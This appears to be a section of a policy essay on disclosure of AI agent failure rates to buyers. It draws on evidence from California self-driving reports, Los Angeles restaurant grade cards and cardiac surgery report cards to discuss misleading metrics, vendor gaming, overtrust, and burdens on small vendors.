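Good vendors have other reasons not to disclose. Dranove and Jin note that a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish a worse one later, which is a real concern for a startup that changes its agent every month. They also cite cigarette makers, none of which wanted to disclose long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. In Hotz and Xiao's model, voluntary and compulsory disclosure can lead to different outcomes because better information can intensify price competition so much that even high-quality firms prefer not to disclose.

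### Measures that mislead

California required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements for years, then dropped the measure. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the self-driving mode after the technology failed or when safety required it. Each company had to judge what safety required, so two companies could count the same event differently.

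The reports also left out a growing part of the industry. Companies logged more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, but they did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the old reporting requirement in 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now count a takeover only when a malfunction or degraded performance prevents the system from driving reliably. They also report vehicles that get stuck, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,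 Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Monthly reports began on 26 August (California DMV, *Reporting Requirements*, 2026), so it is too early to know whether the new measures work better. Stakeholders had asked for the narrower count, partly to reduce the reporting burden, so safety was not the only consideration.

The closest equivalent for an invoice agent is a handover to a clerk. Suppose one agent hands over 48 of 1,000 invoices and sends two payments to the wrong account, while another hands over ten and misdirects eight payments. Ranking the agents by fewest handovers would put the second one first, even though it misdirected more payments.

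Chance can also distort the comparison. If the vendors with failure rates of 2% and 4% each test 200 invoices, the worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about 15% of the time. With 1,000 invoices each, that falls to about 0.5%.

Human graders can add errors. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions and concluded that differences between inspectors undermined New York's grades. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes how Seattle and the surrounding county later tried to fix this problem with grades that combine several inspections and compare each restaurant with others in the same inspector's area. Agent testers could likewise combine several rounds of tests and compare only agents that ran in the same environment.

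These problems are a stronger reason to improve the measures than to keep results secret. A disclosure can be useful without ranking every vendor correctly. For example, a count of wrong payments from 1,000 randomly chosen invoices would distinguish an agent that gets 2% of payments wrong from one that gets 10% wrong, though the sample would be too small to distinguish an agent that misdirects one payment in 5,000 from one that misdirects one in 10,000.

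### Buyers who read and buyers who don't

Los Angeles County provides the best-known evidence that customers act on a simple disclosure. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card, and participating cities required owners to display it in the window. Jin and Leslie combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B, on average.

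Other disclosures have had less effect. Dranove and Jin report that most patients don't know that hospital report cards exist. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) cites a study in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated nursing homes, but the effect was minimal.

A diner sees a restaurant's hygiene grade while deciding whether to go in, but a table of failure rates may reach a buyer among dozens of attachments to a bid. Unlike diners, many buyers of agents employ people to read such documents. These reviewers could still overlook the risk if the figures don't match how the buyer plans to use the agent, or if their scoring sheet has no place for a failure rate.

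Disclosure can work even if only some buyers read the figures. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers who each pay €36,000 a year. If 10% of them compare failure rates and leave for a better agent, the vendor loses €720,000 a year, which may well exceed the cost of fixing the fault. If the vendor fixes it, the other customers get the improved agent too. This works less well if the vendor can quietly give its most attentive customers extra help, such as an engineer who checks their invoices, instead of fixing the agent.

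### Better agents or better-looking figures

Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% in 2003. Because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These fell by 20%, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner.

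That finding has not held up well. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. The researchers also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The benefit disappeared when they corrected the statistical model.

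According to *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), Jin and Leslie accepted in a 2019 reply that one of their original assumptions might be wrong, but suggested that the benefits of grading could have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho consider a spread across ten counties and 55,000 square miles implausible, especially as the main source of the outbreak appears to have been a single egg ranch.

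Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded still stands. Without the hospital data, however, it is harder to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Agents have no equivalent of hospital records, so if every vendor's published failure rate fell by half, nobody could check the drop against an independent count of misdirected payments.

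Los Angeles also had public inspectors, who carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003, so customers could assume that a restaurant without a card in its window had still been graded. Hygiene improved almost as much in cities where display was voluntary as in those where it was compulsory, though Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected a mandate. A voluntary format for agents would start without inspectors, and probably without the expectation of a mandate.

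Report cards on heart surgeons are a clearer warning about gaming. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery patients. The states adjusted these rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that don't appear in the data. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in these two states with those elsewhere, using records of about 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994.

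Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The average heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker and depended on when the researchers assumed the cards took effect.

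The cards also did some good, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies that found large improvements in New York had mostly looked only at patients who had surgery, whom surgeons could select. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012), which also draws on later work by Chen and Meinecke, concludes that only public report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons choose. If agents are similar, sellers who show their figures only under confidentiality agreements will have less reason both to game them and to improve.

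The seller of an agent can avoid hard cases more easily than a surgeon can. The invoice agent that struggles with foreign invoices fails 3.9% of the time at a company with few of them. If the seller stops accepting customers with foreign invoices, its failure rate falls to 2% even though the agent hasn't improved. Refusing those customers may do little harm, and could even be sensible, if they keep their clerks, but it would do more harm if they used a worse agent instead.

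Hospital report cards in California and Wisconsin suggest a partial remedy, because they reported deaths among everyone with an illness, not only those who had an operation. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection there, and heart failure among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. This support is weak, because they doubted that the cards had influenced treatment much, and California's dated only from 1994. The principle is still sound, and a vendor should count every invoice that arrives, including those its agent refuses or passes to a clerk, and report foreign and domestic invoices separately.

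Firms can also game the form by neglecting whatever it leaves out. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and cut back on others. The maker of an invoice agent might improve its published payment accuracy and postpone work on prompt injection. Separate lines for several kinds of failure would reduce this risk, but they would also make the form longer and more expensive to complete.

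If disclosure becomes standard, vendors will probably respond partly by improving their agents and partly by gaming what they disclose. They are most likely to make real improvements where doing so takes less work than gaming, as with a payment cap that an engineer can add in a day. They are least likely to reduce rare errors, which are hard to fix and which an ordinary test would seldom catch.

### Too much trust

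Better figures can lead to worse outcomes if buyers remove other safeguards. For example, a company's agent might prepare 12 wrong payments a month, of which a clerk stops all but two or three. After reading the disclosure for a better agent that makes only six errors a month, the company switches to it and reassigns the clerk. All six wrong payments now go out, at least doubling the company's losses.

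Disclosure can make people trust too much. Dranove and Jin describe research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Listeners don't discount the advice enough, and the advisers may feel free to exaggerate further because they have given a warning. A seller that admits its agent has a 2% failure rate may seem so candid that a buyer doesn't ask who chose the test cases.

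Safer agents can still cause more harm in total if companies give them more work. Suppose the rate of misdirected payments falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, and this persuades companies to let agents handle three million invoices instead of one million. Agents would then misdirect 3,000 payments instead of 2,000. Whether payments became safer overall depends on the error rate of the clerks who used to handle the other two million. If that rate was 0.1%, total errors would fall from 4,000 to 3,000, but if it was only 0.02%, they would rise from 2,400 to 3,000.

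None of this justifies withholding figures, since buyers who have none already trust agents because of a demonstration or a badge. A disclosure like the one-page example can also warn buyers how much depends on the clerk. But the buyers who drop safeguards too quickly may be the ones who don't read that warning.

Policymakers can also be too trusting. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie's study. In 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified, someone cited the fall in illness that later proved doubtful.

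### Who could make disclosure standard

Each group that could ask for standard figures has a reason to let another group go first, because the first to insist on them bears much of the burden and everyone else can use the result.

| Group | What it could require | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Large public buyers | The number of runs, exclusions and failures by severity, as a condition of bidding | Fewer bids, and too few staff who can judge the answers |
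| Insurers | Measured failure rates before they offer cover | They can exclude AI losses instead, and private data gives them an edge over rivals |
| Contest organisers | Points for reporting how many runs a team tried and how many failed | New teams have little data, and organisers want many entrants |
| Investors | Access to test logs and customers' records before they invest | Founders can take money from someone less demanding, and growth may pay off whatever the failure rate |
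| Legislators | A common format, with penalties for false figures | Sellers lobby harder than scattered buyers, and a bad measure is slow to change |

Large public buyers seem best placed to start requiring standard disclosure. They can refuse to sign without it, write the right to inspect logs into the contract, and publish vendors' answers for smaller buyers to use. The GovAI Coalition's form already includes a question about current performance, and a few more about test runs, exclusions and the severity of failures would produce a usable failure rate. An agency that needs an agent by the end of its budget year may still accept an incomplete form, especially if only two vendors have bid.

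Contest organisers could act soonest, since they would only have to add points for disclosure to their rubric. A team that ran its agent 20 times and reported four failures could earn those points without a polished product. Jurors couldn't verify the count, but founders would learn early to keep track of failures. If only one contest did this, some teams would enter another.

Insurers and investors can examine evidence that the public never sees, but they have little reason to share it. An investor who finds a high failure rate may decline to invest without telling anyone, so the next investor has to discover it again. Insurers and investors could require a company to publish a standard disclosure page as a condition of insurance or funding, but none has an obvious reason to do so alone.

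Legislators could make disclosure nearly universal. Dranove and Jin cite Wilson's argument that such laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread over millions of people, while a few motivated sellers bear the costs. A scandal can change this quickly. Los Angeles County voted for its grade cards a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Hsu and colleagues expect that if a serious incident at a bank forced regulators to act before a shared framework existed, the response would be crude and would also hold back beneficial agents.

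A disclosure format set by law could also become outdated. California published its proposal to change the self-driving rules in April 2025, and the changes took effect on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). That pace is reasonable for cars, but when Epoch tested AI models on its own work, the ranking of the leading models changed between October and November. A law would do better to specify what a vendor must state, such as the number of runs and the definition of failure, and leave the tests to a body that can update them more often.

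A law that requires vendors to publish any tests they run could backfire. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding. A vendor of agents could likewise decide not to look for rare errors. Legislators would therefore also have to require a minimum amount of testing, which again raises the question of cost.

### The burden on small vendors

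Testing costs are largely fixed, while the benefit of a good result grows with sales. Suppose two vendors' agents each fail 2% of the time, and buyers assume a 6% failure rate for any vendor that doesn't disclose its own. Disclosure costs €30,000 a year, and revenue rises by 2% for each percentage point by which buyers lower their estimate of the failure rate. Disclosing would bring in an extra €800,000 for a vendor with €10 million in sales, but only €24,000 for a startup with €300,000 in sales. That is less than disclosure costs, so the startup doesn't disclose, even though its agent is just as good.

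Once the larger vendors have disclosed, buyers may read the startup's silence as a sign of a bad agent. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim similarly find that when good products are certified, the average quality of the uncertified ones falls, which can drive some good producers out of the market. If certification is costly, it may leave society worse off overall.

A small vendor also has fewer cases to report. If its agent misdirected no payments across 300 invoices, it can report an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of such errors, while a large vendor with none across 30,000 can report about 0.01%. A buyer who compares only these limits will choose the large vendor, even if the agents are identical.

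Disclosure can help newcomers most, because an unknown startup can't rely on its name as an established company can, and has few other ways to prove that its agent is better. Dranove and Jin mention the conventional view that strong reviews in Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products, were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s. But the magazine chose and tested the cars itself, so the carmakers didn't have to pay for the testing.

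Requirements could rise with the harm an agent can do. A startup whose agent only prepares payments for a clerk might report results on 200 randomly chosen invoices, while one whose agent sends money on its own would have to test thousands. *Certification Design with Common Values* offers some theoretical support for undemanding formats. In its model, a regulator who wants the most transparency prefers a less precise certificate, because more sellers adopt it and the market learns more overall. Hsu and colleagues designed the lowest level of their profile to be inexpensive, though that level can't provide a failure rate.

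How much work a standard disclosure creates for startups depends largely on whether it replaces other paperwork. Suppose a startup answers 40 buyers' questionnaires a year and spends two working days on each, for a total of 80 days. If a standard disclosure takes 20 days to prepare and cuts each questionnaire to one day, the total falls to 60. If buyers ask for the disclosure but also keep their old forms, the total rises to 100.
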